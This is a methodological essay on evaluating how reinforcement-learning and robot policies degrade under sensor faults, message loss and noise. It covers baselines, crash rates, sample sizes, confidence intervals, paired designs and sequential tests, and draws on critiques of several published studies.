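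The study includes two policies that never receive messages, which are useful for comparison. A version of the main policy succeeded 31% of the time, and a simpler imitation policy succeeded 62% of the time. The simpler policy is the better baseline because a designer who expected an unreliable radio link could use it instead. The most useful point on the curve would be the loss rate at which the communicating policy drops below 62% on the same episodes.

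The researchers trained the policy without message loss and attribute its tolerance entirely to how it runs. At each step it makes a short plan, carries out the first action and uses the rest as the starting point for the next plan, so a robot without messages can continue what it was doing. But in part of the training, the policy generated actions with an empty message, so it had practised acting without messages and the test was not fully zero-shot. The researchers also trained a variant without that part, which succeeded 87% of the time when all messages were delivered. Running the same sweep on this variant would help separate the two explanations.

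### Why one fault level is not enough

Akin, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Cooperation Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also described a loss of performance as graceful, after replacing one agent's audio with zeros on half of the steps. They withdrew the paper eight days after posting it because errors in the code had invalidated all its results. Even with correct code, the test could not have shown how performance declines as audio loss increases, because it used only one level of loss.

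*CALF* (2026) has the same limitation in its main comparison. Cart-pole policies trained in a clean simulation averaged a return of 495 in that simulation and 92 over a degraded real Wi-Fi link, across ten training seeds with 50 episodes each. These results are strong evidence of a large loss, but many different curves could connect them. The table shows three invented curves that share their first and last values.

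| Fault probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Early drop | 90% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Late drop | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 50% |

Testing only at fault probabilities of 0 and 0.4 would not distinguish these policies, although at 0.1 the best would succeed in 90% of episodes and the worst in 52%. Fitting the independent-damage curve from the tests with replaced actions would not solve the problem, because the curve has one free value and can match a single faulty level exactly even if faults compound.

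### Policies that ignore the failed sensor

A falling curve can mean that the task needs the lost information, or that the policy reacts badly to a false reading it could have done without. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, provide an early comparison that helps separate these explanations. They made simulated robots walk, run or swim by moving each joint in a fixed rhythm:

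desired joint position = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

Here a sets the size of the movement, b its centre and φ its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θ advances at one fixed speed during half of the cycle and at another during the other half. An optimiser chose these values before the test, and the policy takes no observations.

The researchers then corrupted one value in the observations of policies trained with SAC and other algorithms. They added noise to the value, set it to zero or set it to a constant 5. SAC's performance fell quickly, while the oscillators, which use no observations, were unaffected. Random pushes did harm the oscillators, because they cannot react to a push without observations.

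SAC performed much better under the noise when it had also trained with noise on that value, apparently because it learned to ignore the value. This suggests that the ordinary SAC policy did worse because it had come to depend on a reading it didn't need, not because it had lost essential information.

The oscillators still depended partly on sensors, however. A simple low-level controller used readings of the actual joint positions to convert the desired positions into motor torques. Those readings stayed correct because the injected faults changed only what the policy received. On a real robot, a broken joint sensor might mislead the controller too.

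### Percentage retained

The oscillators kept 100% of their nominal return under every sensor fault, but that return was lower than SAC's. The last column of this table shows how much of its return SAC could lose before doing worse than the oscillators.

| Simulated robot | SAC, no faults | Oscillators | Loss that makes SAC equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 | 77% |
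| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,508 | 53% |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 | Already worse |

On HalfCheetah, a SAC policy that kept only 30% of its return would still score higher than oscillators that kept all of theirs. Percentage retained therefore makes weak policies look better than they are, and a report should always give the raw scores beside it.

The simpler policy can also perform better outright. On a real four-legged robot, the oscillators walked at 0.36 metres per second and SAC at 0.04, although SAC had been faster in simulation. Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's poor result to its jerky motor commands, not to a sensor fault.

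### Missing depth in robot-arm tests

*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) compares policies with and without the sensor that fails, in this case a depth sensor. The policies learned by imitation to pick up a cube with a simulated robot arm, using colour images from two cameras. Most also received depth, the distance to each point in the image.

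Depth cameras have two main faults. Their readings contain small errors (noise), and parts of the image have no reading (holes). The researchers measured both on a real wrist camera and reproduced them in simulation. They simulated each hole as a square block of pixels with a depth of zero, which a separate validity mask marked as missing.

The researchers used three image encoders, the part of the network that processes the colour images. They trained each configuration with eight seeds and ran 200 episodes per seed. In one sweep, the depth data had holes during testing but not during training. The table gives the policies' success rates in that sweep, calculated from the published averages and changes.

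| Image encoder | Policy without depth | 0% holes | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.1% | 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.9% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 41.0% |
| DINOv2 | 76.2% | 86.1% | 79.7% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| MoGe-2 | 69.0% | 79.0% | 68.9% | 50.6% | 41.9% | 40.0% |

The 16.1% column matches the real camera's hole rate at the simulated working distance. At that rate, the depth policies did worse on average than policies that had never received depth, by 4.1 points for ResNet-18, 14.2 for DINOv2 and 27.1 for MoGe-2. Adding 20 times the camera's normal noise had much less effect, changing success by at most 1.1 points for policies trained on perfect depth.

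The comparison also shows another weakness of percentage retained. With 0.5% holes, the MoGe-2 policy kept 87% of its nominal success, which sounds good, but it had lost the whole benefit of depth. If S is success under the fault, S₀ is nominal success and B is the success of a policy without the sensor, the share of the benefit that remains is

(S − B) / (S₀ − B)

For MoGe-2, this ratio is about −1% with 0.5% holes and −184% with 2.0% holes. A negative value means the robot would do better without the sensor. The ratio becomes unstable when the benefit S₀ − B is small, so a report should also give the differences in points.

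### How strong the depth evidence is

With many comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance. The Holm correction allows for this. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

At the camera's hole rate, policies fell below the no-depth baseline with p-values of 0.002 for MoGe-2, 0.013 for DINOv2 and 0.258 for ResNet-18. Rasool and colleagues describe the first two as significant before correction. Both would also pass a Holm correction for these three tests alone, with limits of 0.017 and 0.025. If the correction covered all three encoders at all eight hole rates in the sweep, the strictest limit would be about 0.002 and the DINOv2 result would probably fail. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for MoGe-2, weaker for DINOv2 and inconclusive for ResNet-18.

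In a different comparison, the researchers trained some policies with holes at the camera's rate and others without, and tested each under its own training conditions. The holes lowered success by 11.2 points for ResNet-18, 8.1 for DINOv2 and 9.7 for MoGe-2, and by 12.9 points in a cube-stacking task with ResNet-18. All four differences remained significant after the correction. They show that holes removed most of the benefit of depth, but they are not zero-shot results and do not show that a depth policy does worse than one without depth.

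### Building a fair baseline

A trained policy with its sensor switched off can perform much worse than a policy trained without that sensor. When the researchers replaced the depth image with a single uniform distance, policies trained on hole-free depth scored 25 to 42 points below policies that had never received depth. The uniform image was unfamiliar to them, which lowered their scores beyond the effect of losing depth information. Using these scores as the baseline would set it far too low, and almost any decline would look acceptable by comparison.

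Adding a sensor also enlarges the network, which can change performance even if the readings are useless. To test for this, the researchers trained policies with a constant depth value. Compared with policies that had no depth input, success changed by between −7.1 and +3.3 points in cube picking and by +9.1 points in cube stacking. This second baseline helps separate the value of the readings from the effect of a larger network.

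### Why a curve can be flat

A policy that ignores a sensor will tolerate losing it. The policies trained with holes at the camera's rate had largely learned to ignore depth, since giving them depth from a different scene changed success by at most 2.4 points. Removing the holes during testing did not help them either. A sweep over missing depth could therefore produce a flat curve for a policy that barely uses its depth camera. Swapping in another scene's readings is a good check for this because they look normal but contain the wrong information.

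A curve can also be flat because the task is too easy or too hard. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) tested a simulated swarm of 25 drones that had to reach a defended target while a share of their communication links failed.

| Controller | 0% of links lost | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned, with link loss in training | 35% | 40% | 50% | 62% |
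| Learned, full method | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The fixed rules always succeed, so the table cannot show whether losing links brought the swarm closer to failure. The full method almost never succeeds, so its success rate has little room to fall. The success rate in the middle row rises as more links fail, but the standard deviation across its five training seeds was about 30 points at every level, so the rise could be due to chance.

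Varying the task's difficulty can reveal a decline that would otherwise be missed. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), agents had to find routes through a shared map while random noise replaced some of their messages. Groups of up to 32 agents could still solve the tasks with half of the messages replaced, but replacing messages clearly lowered success in groups of 48 or more. In a sweep with only 32 agents, the messages would have appeared to matter little.

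Weak faults can have the same effect. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) found little difference between light, medium and heavy message loss. The researchers suggest that the periods of message loss may have been too rare or too short to disrupt teamwork, and that the 25-step episodes may have ended before the harm could appear.

Faults can also reach their maximum severity before the failure probability reaches the end of its axis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) tested teams of five drones in which each drone could fail at every step, with a probability from 0 to 1. A policy trained only with five drones performed much worse as this probability rose, while one trained with different team sizes kept a high success rate. Neither policy had trained with failures during an episode.

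However, the simulator never let the last drone fail. If failed drones do not return, a team of five shrinks to one after about 13 steps at a failure probability of 0.1, and after one step at a probability of 1. Most of the sweep therefore tests nearly the same situation, a single drone working alone. The second policy's high success rate shows that it can handle small teams, but a flat line from 0.1 to 1 would be little evidence that it copes with more severe faults.

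### How spacing creates or hides a cliff

In the example of memory errors, a logarithmic axis made a smooth decline look like a cliff. The depth results show the opposite problem. Each hole rate in the sweep was double the one before, so a logarithmic axis would space the levels evenly and show MoGe-2 declining over several of them. Measured per percentage point of holes, the decline is extremely uneven:

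| Change in hole rate | Success lost | Loss per percentage point of holes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.5% | 10.1 points | 20 points |
| 0.5% to 2.0% | 18.3 points | 12 points |
| 2.0% to 16.1% | 8.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 16.1% to 64.3% | 1.9 points | 0.04 points |

On a linear axis, almost all of the decline would appear as a steep drop at the left edge. A sweep with levels at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% would show one drop of nearly 40 points followed by a plateau, and a reader could not tell whether the drop came at 1% or at 19%.

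The way the simulator makes holes may help explain this shape. It divides the image into 256 blocks, each of which can go missing independently. With 0.5% holes, about one block is missing on average, and 72% of images have at least one missing block. With 2.0% holes, over 99% do. If the policy reacts mainly to whether anything is missing, most of the harm should occur at very low hole rates, as it did. The study did not test this explanation directly.

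Uneven spacing also makes it hard to compare drops within a curve. On MEMBOT's plate-slide task, success fell by 32 points when the share of lost observations rose from 25% to 50%, the largest drop between neighbouring levels. But the decline was steepest between 15% and 25%, where success fell by 29 points over a much smaller range.

To check for a cliff, an experimenter can run new episodes at a failure probability midway between the two adjacent levels with the largest drop in performance. If the drop splits about evenly between the two halves, the decline is gradual at that scale. If nearly all of it falls in one half, the experimenter can test the midpoint of that half to locate the cliff more precisely, provided each level has enough episodes to distinguish a real drop from chance.

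### A working definition

A useful definition of graceful degradation needs five separate measurements over a stated range of faults:

| Part | What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal performance | Success without faults | A weak policy with little to lose |
| Slope | Points lost per unit of fault | A steady decline that is too fast |
| Largest drop | Biggest fall between neighbouring levels, and the distance between them | A cliff |
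| Minimum acceptable level | The lowest success allowed, and the fault level at which the policy falls below it | A policy that a simpler one could replace |
| Crash rate | Share of episodes with a crash, at every level | Failures that do harm |

The experimenter sets a limit for each of the five parts before the test and calls the decline graceful only if the policy meets every limit. The minimum success rate should at least match that of the best available policy that ignores the faulty sensor. It may need to be higher, because a robot that beats a poor alternative can still be too unreliable to use.

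Suppose a designer requires 75% nominal success and sets the minimum success rate under faults at that of the policy without depth. The MoGe-2 policy meets the nominal requirement, with 79.0% success. Its success rate is level with the minimum at 0.5% holes and 18 percentage points below it at 2.0%, so its decline is not graceful over that range. Over the range of noise tested, the decline with the same encoder could well qualify as graceful. The study reports no crash rates, so readers cannot judge the fifth part for either fault.

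A single summary number hides these distinctions. *MUTE* (2026) presents a method for removing unneeded messages between agents. It summarises each sweep by the area under the curve of win rate against message loss. In one combat game, its method scored 0.81 and the next best scored 0.19. The curves show that the method kept winning about 90% of games until the loss rate approached 80%, while the win rates of several others fell sharply once the loss rate passed 20% to 30%.

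The area alone cannot show such a threshold. A policy that wins half of its games at every loss rate has an area of 0.5, and so does one that wins every game until half of the messages are lost and none after that.

### Stopping and crashing

Two policies can have the same success curve and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that each succeeds in 60% of episodes at some fault level. The first stops safely in 35% and crashes in 5%, while the second stops in 5% and crashes in 35%. The average cost of an episode is

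stop rate × cost of a stop + crash rate × cost of a crash

If a stop costs 1 unit and a crash costs 20, the first policy costs 1.35 units per episode and the second costs 7.05.

A policy that succeeds less often can be the better choice. In the maze tests with lidar noise, training with faults nearly doubled the success rate in the largest zone, but led to 27 more crashes and 50 fewer timeouts per 100 episodes. If a crash is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a timeout, the policy trained without faults does less harm.

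In the message-loss study, nearly every failure was a collision. Without communication, 31% of robots succeeded and 69% collided. Koirala and Campbell plot only success against message loss, but a fall in that curve probably means a similar rise in collisions. Continuing an old plan keeps the robots moving when they know little about each other. It would be useful to compare this with a rule that slows or stops a robot after several steps without messages. That rule might lower success but prevent many of the collisions. However, a stopped robot can also block the others' routes, and a drone that stops still has to hover or land.

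## How many episodes and trained policies a sweep needs

Suppose an experimenter tests one policy at five equally spaced fault levels, with 100 independent episodes at each. The policy succeeds 92, 94, 89, 90 and 80 times. The curve looks flat and then drops, but chance could account for some of that shape.

An interval for each level shows how much. The simple margin formula from the memory-error tests fails near 0% and 100%. After five successes in five trials, for example, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a measured success rate S over n episodes, its two ends are

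(S + z²/2n ± z × √(S(1 − S)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Fault level | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no faults) | 92 of 100 | 85.0% to 95.9% |
| 2 | 94 of 100 | 87.5% to 97.2% |
| 3 | 89 of 100 | 81.4% to 93.7% |
| 4 | 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 5 | 80 of 100 | 71.1% to 86.7% |

Levels 4 and 5 may differ even though their intervals overlap. The difference between them is 10 points with a margin of error of 9.8 points, so its interval only just excludes zero.

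### Testing for a trend

Comparing levels two at a time ignores their order. The Cochran–Armitage test uses the order by asking whether success tends to fall as the fault level rises. Each level gets an evenly spaced score d, here −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If x is the number of successes at a level and S is now the overall success rate, then

z = Σ d × x / √(n × S(1 − S) × Σ d²)

For the invented sweep, the numerator is −28 and the denominator is √(100 × 0.89 × 0.11 × 10), or 9.9. This gives z = −2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005, which is good evidence of a decline. A chi-squared test on the same data, which ignores the order of the levels, gives weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.02.

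Without level 5, z is only −0.9, so nearly all the evidence for a decline comes from that level. The trend test alone cannot show this, because a steady decline, with successes of 95, 92, 89, 86 and 83, would give almost the same result (z = −3.0).

### What a flat stretch can show

The policy succeeded in 92% of episodes at level 1 and 90% at level 4. The margin of error on that 2-point difference is about 8 points, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 6. These results are too imprecise to establish whether the policy's performance declines over these levels or is robust to them.

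To claim robustness, the experimenter has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice, and show that the true loss is smaller. With 95% confidence, the loss between levels 1 and 4 is at most 2 + 1.645 × 4.0, or 8.6 points. The policy therefore passes with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 5. The experimenter should choose the margin before the test because that choice decides the result. A full equivalence test also rules out a gain as large as the margin, but a sweep usually needs only the test for losses.

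Small margins need many episodes. If true success is 90% at both levels, an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 5 points takes

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 445 episodes per level

A margin of 10 points takes about 111.

Chance also makes flat curves look uneven. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 90% at all six levels of a sweep, and each level is tested with 100 episodes. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages 2.53 standard errors, or 7.6 points. A policy that the faults do not affect could therefore easily score 93% at one level and 86% at another. With 1,000 episodes per level, the average gap shrinks to 2.4 points.

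### Sample sizes in practice

Many robot tests use far fewer than 100 episodes. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for robot hands. Of the 39 with a reported number of real-robot trials per condition, 16 used ten trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also runs ten episodes per task. It gives the margin of error as about 30 percentage points when success is near 50% and 19 points when it is near 90%. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

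Telling two rates apart takes more data than estimating one. Separating 60% from 70% success, for example, takes about 356 independent trials per policy. This allows a 5% chance of a false positive and gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simple formula comes close to this figure:

n = 7.85 × (A(1 − A) + B(1 − B)) / (A − B)²

Here A and B are the two true success rates, and n is the number of episodes for each.

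| Success rates to separate | Episodes for each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 |

In *SPIN*, Fan and Han (2026) ran only five trials per level. They tested controllers for a swarm of ten simulated drones at five levels of sensor noise and five rates of dropped readings. SPIN itself is not trained by reinforcement learning, but MAPPO, one of the controllers they compared it with, is. Fan and Han note that several controllers did not respond to the faults in a consistent direction, and they plotted only the measured points for the noise tests.

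Their fault-free results show how little five trials can establish. In a task with several goals, MAPPO reduced the drones' average distance to their goals by 11.1 units, with a standard deviation of 9.6 across trials. The 95% margin on that average is 2.78 × 9.6/√5, or about 12 units, which is larger than the reduction itself, so MAPPO may not bring the drones closer to their goals at all. If trials vary as much under noise, the averages at two unpaired noise levels would have to differ by more than about 14 units to stand out from the variation between trials, and the average distance without noise was only 15.1 units. Smaller bumps in the curve are therefore no evidence that noise helps or harms.

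### Five successes in five trials

Real-robot tests are often small because people must reset the scene by hand. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on six tasks it had learned by imitation. In the fault condition, the policy had a 10% chance of losing all camera input each time it planned a new batch of movements. The proposed method trained the policy with missing inputs, so its test was not zero-shot.

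With this method, the robot stood a fallen bottle upright in five of five trials, both with and without vision loss. The Wilson interval for five successes in five trials is 57% to 100%. When all n trials succeed, the interval's lower end is n/(n + 3.84), which gives 72% for ten trials and first exceeds 95% at 73 trials. The same formula applies to crashes, so an experimenter needs 381 episodes without a crash to bring the upper end of the interval for the crash rate below 1%.

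On another task, pulling out a plug, successes rose from three of five with normal vision to five of five with vision loss. Shikada and colleagues caution that the small number of trials may explain such changes. If vision loss made no difference, both failures would still fall in the same condition 44% of the time.

Combining the six tasks gives clearer results. A policy trained in the ordinary way dropped from 14 successes in 30 trials to 2 in 30, and the Wilson intervals (30% to 64% and 2% to 21%) do not overlap. The proposed method succeeded in 15 of 30 trials in both conditions. If we treat the trials as one sample, the margin of error on its zero change is about 25 percentage points. Thirty trials per condition were therefore enough to detect a collapse, but not to rule out a moderate loss.

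### Policies count separately from episodes

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully) emphasises that even a fixed policy gets different results from one episode to the next. Running more episodes averages out this variation, but it does not show how much policies from other training runs would differ.

*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) compares two algorithms by testing the final policy from each training seed under increasing motor noise. The ordinary TD3 policies performed well on average, but results varied widely between seeds. Testing only one policy could have made the algorithm look much better or worse than it did on average.

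Suppose that a fault lowers average success from 90% to 85%, and that the size of this drop varies between policies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of the measured average drop is then

(variance between policies) / (number of policies) + (episode variance) / (total episodes per level)

where the episode variance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15. The table gives the resulting 95% margin, allowing for the difficulty of estimating the spread from a few policies.

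| Policies | Episodes per policy and level | Total per level | Margin on the average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 999 | 14 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 7.4 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |

Going from five policies to ten narrows the margin of error more than running ten times as many episodes on the same five. Ten policies with 100 episodes each at every level is a reasonable target for a simulated sweep that compares algorithms, although it would still barely detect a 5-point drop. Training ten policies may take more time or compute than is available. For sweeps with three seeds, Abuelsamen recommends reporting the range of results and stating that it is not a confidence interval.

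An experimenter who plans to use one particular policy needs to test only that policy, over many episodes. The conclusion then applies to that policy, not to the algorithm that produced it.

The word "seed" can refer to the random numbers used in training or in testing, so a reported number of seeds can leave it unclear whether the trained policies varied or only the episodes. Fan and Han trained MAPPO for each task and then evaluated it with five rollout seeds. The spread of those results measures variation between episodes, not between training runs.

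Lasting faults add another source of variation, because episodes that share one set of flipped memory bits test only one fault pattern. Drawing a new pattern for each episode gives the most precise average, while repeating each pattern a few times shows whether some patterns are much worse than others.

### Resampling by training seed

A method called the bootstrap can turn results from several policies into an interval. To respect the differences between training runs, the experimenter resamples whole policies instead of single episodes:

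1. From the k trained policies, draw k at random, allowing repeats.
2. For each policy drawn, take all of its episodes at every fault level.
3. Recalculate the result of interest, such as the average drop or the slope.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose five policies each run 200 episodes at each of two levels, and their success rates drop by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 31 points, so that average success falls 9 points, from 92% to 83%. Treating the 1,000 episodes at each level as independent gives an interval of about 6 to 12 points for the average drop. Resampling policies gives about 3 to 20 points, because the average depends heavily on the policy that dropped 31 points, which is missing from about a third of the resamples and appears at least twice in about a quarter of them.

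Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because five policies are too few to show how often training produces a bad one. If all five had coped well, the true share of good policies could still be as low as 57%.

The same procedure works for survival curves and other measures of time to failure.

### ARCUS-H: 979,200 episodes, 51 configurations

In *ARCUS-H*, Zinebi tested trained policies in 51 configurations, each pairing an algorithm with a simulated task. With eight stress schedules and ten seeds per configuration, the tests totaled 979,200 episodes, or 240 for each seed under each schedule.

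Many of those episodes probably contained no stress. An earlier version of *ARCUS-H* ran 40 episodes before the stress, 40 during it and 40 afterwards. If the larger test kept this design, at most a third of its episodes ran under stress.

A forum post on the *ARCUS-H* results reports that reward explains 3.7% of the variance in stability under stress, but it also gives a correlation of 0.24 and an explained variance of 5.7%. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so 5.7% is consistent with 0.24, while 3.7% would need a correlation of about 0.19. Zinebi also gives 5.7% in the release's abstract.

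Both figures are less certain than they look. The post's interval for the correlation, 0.111 to 0.354, corresponds to an explained variance between about 1% and 13%. Its p-value of 0.00011 matches a calculation that treats 255 observations as independent. Since 255 is five times 51, each of the 51 configurations apparently contributed five observations, which may be closely related. If the five were always identical, the effective number of observations would be 51 and the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.48, which includes zero. The right interval is probably wider than the post's but narrower than this one.

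The post also compares two algorithms. Under noisy observations, SAC policies "collapsed" 92.5% of the time and TD3 policies 61.0% of the time. A collapse means that a combined stability score crossed a threshold based on the policy's own behaviour before the stress, which is different from a crash. The false-positive rate was about 6.1%, slightly above the 5% target, so false alarms explain little of the 31.5-point gap.

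A more serious question is how many trained policies these percentages come from. The sample command in the post passes several seeds to a single saved model, so the seeds change only the test episodes, not the training. If the main test worked the same way, all ten seeds for each configuration were run on one policy. Suppose each algorithm had one policy in each of five tasks, and the gap between the algorithms varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error on the average gap would then be 31 points, however many episodes each policy ran.

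The post attributes the gap to SAC's objective, which rewards varied actions. SAC and TD3 also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that this is the cause. A better test would be to train SAC with several different weights on that reward and repeat the sweep.

An earlier preprint, *ARCUS-H* (2026), reports a correlation of 0.14 between reward and collapse rate (p = 0.364) and takes this to confirm that reward does not capture fragility. But a lack of significance is not evidence that the two are unrelated. The reported values imply about 44 observations and a confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.42, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The comparison also used reward reversal as the stress, which cannot change the actions of a policy that has finished training. The developer accepted this criticism in the *ARCUS-H* discussion and agreed to treat reward faults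 separately.

### Using the same random numbers at every level

An experimenter can often compare fault levels more precisely with the same number of episodes by using the same random numbers at every level. Before each episode, the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for every step. A fault occurs at a step if that step's number is below the fault probability p. The experimenter reuses these numbers and the starting conditions at every level.

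| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.004 | 0.630 | 0.017 | 0.310 | 0.028 |
| p = 0.01 | Fault | – | – | – | – |
| p = 0.02 | Fault | – | Fault | – | – |
| p = 0.03 | Fault | – | Fault | – | Fault |

Each level keeps all the faults of the previous level and adds new ones, so neighbouring levels differ only by the added faults. A similar arrangement of bit errors reduced chance variation in the low-voltage drone tests.

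For faults that start with probability a and end with probability b, one random number per step can control both changes. A working sensor fails if the number is below a, and a failed one recovers if it is above 1 − b. If a + b is at most 1 at every level and b stays the same, raising a adds failed steps without removing any.

The simulator should look up each random number by its step and sensor. If it takes the next number from a common stream instead, one extra fault can shift all the later draws. Details of the fault, such as which action replaces the policy's choice, need their own stored numbers for the same reason.

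Shared draws permit paired comparisons. Suppose that levels 1 and 4 of the invented sweep had used the same 100 starts and random numbers. The policy succeeds at both levels in 89 episodes, only at level 1 in 3, only at level 4 in 1, and at neither in 7. The success rates are still 92% and 90%, but only the four episodes with different outcomes carry information about the difference. Its margin is

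1.96 × √(3 + 1 − (3 − 1)²/100) / 100 = 3.9 points

which is half the margin for independent episodes. This is an approximation, and an exact test is better with so few disagreements.

Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points, if their outcomes disagree in 30% of pairs. Without pairing, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one would take about 94 episodes for each policy.

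Pairing makes estimates of the differences between levels more precise, but not estimates of the curve's overall height, because an unusually easy set of starts raises the results at every level. Pairing also rules out the ordinary trend test, which assumes that results at different levels are independent. The experimenter can instead resample whole episodes, keeping each one's results at all levels together, or whole policies if there are several.

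### Several results from one run

Results from the same run can also be correlated. For example, when two robots collide, both fail, so four robots crossing a shared space do not provide four independent results.

If each run produces m results and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent results. This factor is called the design effect. With four agents per run and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 200 agent results from fifty runs are only as informative as 200/2.5 = 80 independent ones. At 80% success, the margin of error is 8.8 points instead of 5.5. A simple way to avoid the problem is to calculate one score per run, such as the share of agents that succeeded, and analyse the 50 scores.

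Even a weak correlation matters when a run contains many results. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) is a framework for testing factory robots on repeated jobs without resetting the scene, so a part left in the wrong place can affect the next job. With 20 jobs per run and a correlation of 0.1 between jobs in the same run, the design effect is 2.9, so 1,000 jobs provide about as much information as 345 independent jobs.

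### Stopping early without misleading yourself

Running 20 episodes, testing for a difference, and adding 20 more if the result is unclear raises the false-positive rate, because each extra test is another chance for a false positive. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the overall rate is about 14%.

Sequential tests allow repeated looks without this problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) introduced one called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The experimenter first sets the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials. STEP then works out in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each trial. It spreads the permitted false-positive risk evenly over the trials and, within that limit, makes the set of stopping points as large as possible. During the test, the experimenter runs one trial under each condition,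 then uses the two success counts to look up whether to stop.

Snyder and colleagues tested STEP mainly on robot policies trained by imitation, but it works for any policy whose trials end in success or failure. When one policy folded a towel in 56% of trials and another in 92%, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to distinguish them, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. Across three simulated tasks, it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

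One comparison using STEP was in effect a small sweep. A robot had to put a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects present in 20% or 40% of trials. The success rate was 68% with fewer distractions and 59% with more, but STEP was still inconclusive after 100 trials at each setting. If those were the true success rates, the maximum number of trials per setting would have to be about 500.

A 2026 extension, N-SCORE, uses graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, calculate a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

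1 + w × (score under condition A − score under condition B)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen only from earlier trials. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the test concludes that A is better when the total reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If A is no better, the total does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. With w = 0.5 and a constant lead of 0.4, each pair multiplies the total by 1.2, so the test stops after 17 pairs.

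In the reported evaluations, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success or failure. The reduction depends on whether partial progress is a meaningful measure. A robot arm that drops a glass just before reaching the table may have completed 90% of the task, so a fault test should still count crashes separately.

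Both methods assume that trials are independent, and comparing two trained policies with them doesn't show which algorithm is better. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the size of a difference, because the test stops when the observed difference happens to be large. Sequential tests are therefore best for deciding whether a fault level does harm, while a fixed number of episodes is better for drawing the curve.

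### Many comparisons and levels chosen afterwards

A sweep with five levels (one of them fault-free), six fault types and four policies contains 96 comparisons between a faulty level and the fault-free one. If no fault had any effect, about five of these would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Snyder and colleagues test each of three tasks at the 1% level, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 3% or less. The Holm correction, used in the depth-camera study, also limits the overall false-positive rate but is less strict.

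In the invented sweep, comparing level 5 with level 1 gives a p-value of about 0.014. This is not significant after correcting for the comparisons of all four faulty levels with level 1, because the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The apparent cliff between levels 4 and 5 has a p-value of 0.048, which is also not significant after correcting for all four neighbouring pairs. The trend test needs no such correction if it was the only test planned in advance. The data therefore support a decline somewhere in the range more strongly than a cliff between two particular levels.

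Choosing the range after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Leaving out level 5 changes z from −2.8 to −0.9, so an experimenter could hide the decline by reporting only the first four levels. An experimenter could also create an apparent decline by extending the sweep until some level looks bad. The experimenter should use a separate pilot run to find a sensible range, fix the levels and the main test before the sweep, and report every level tested.

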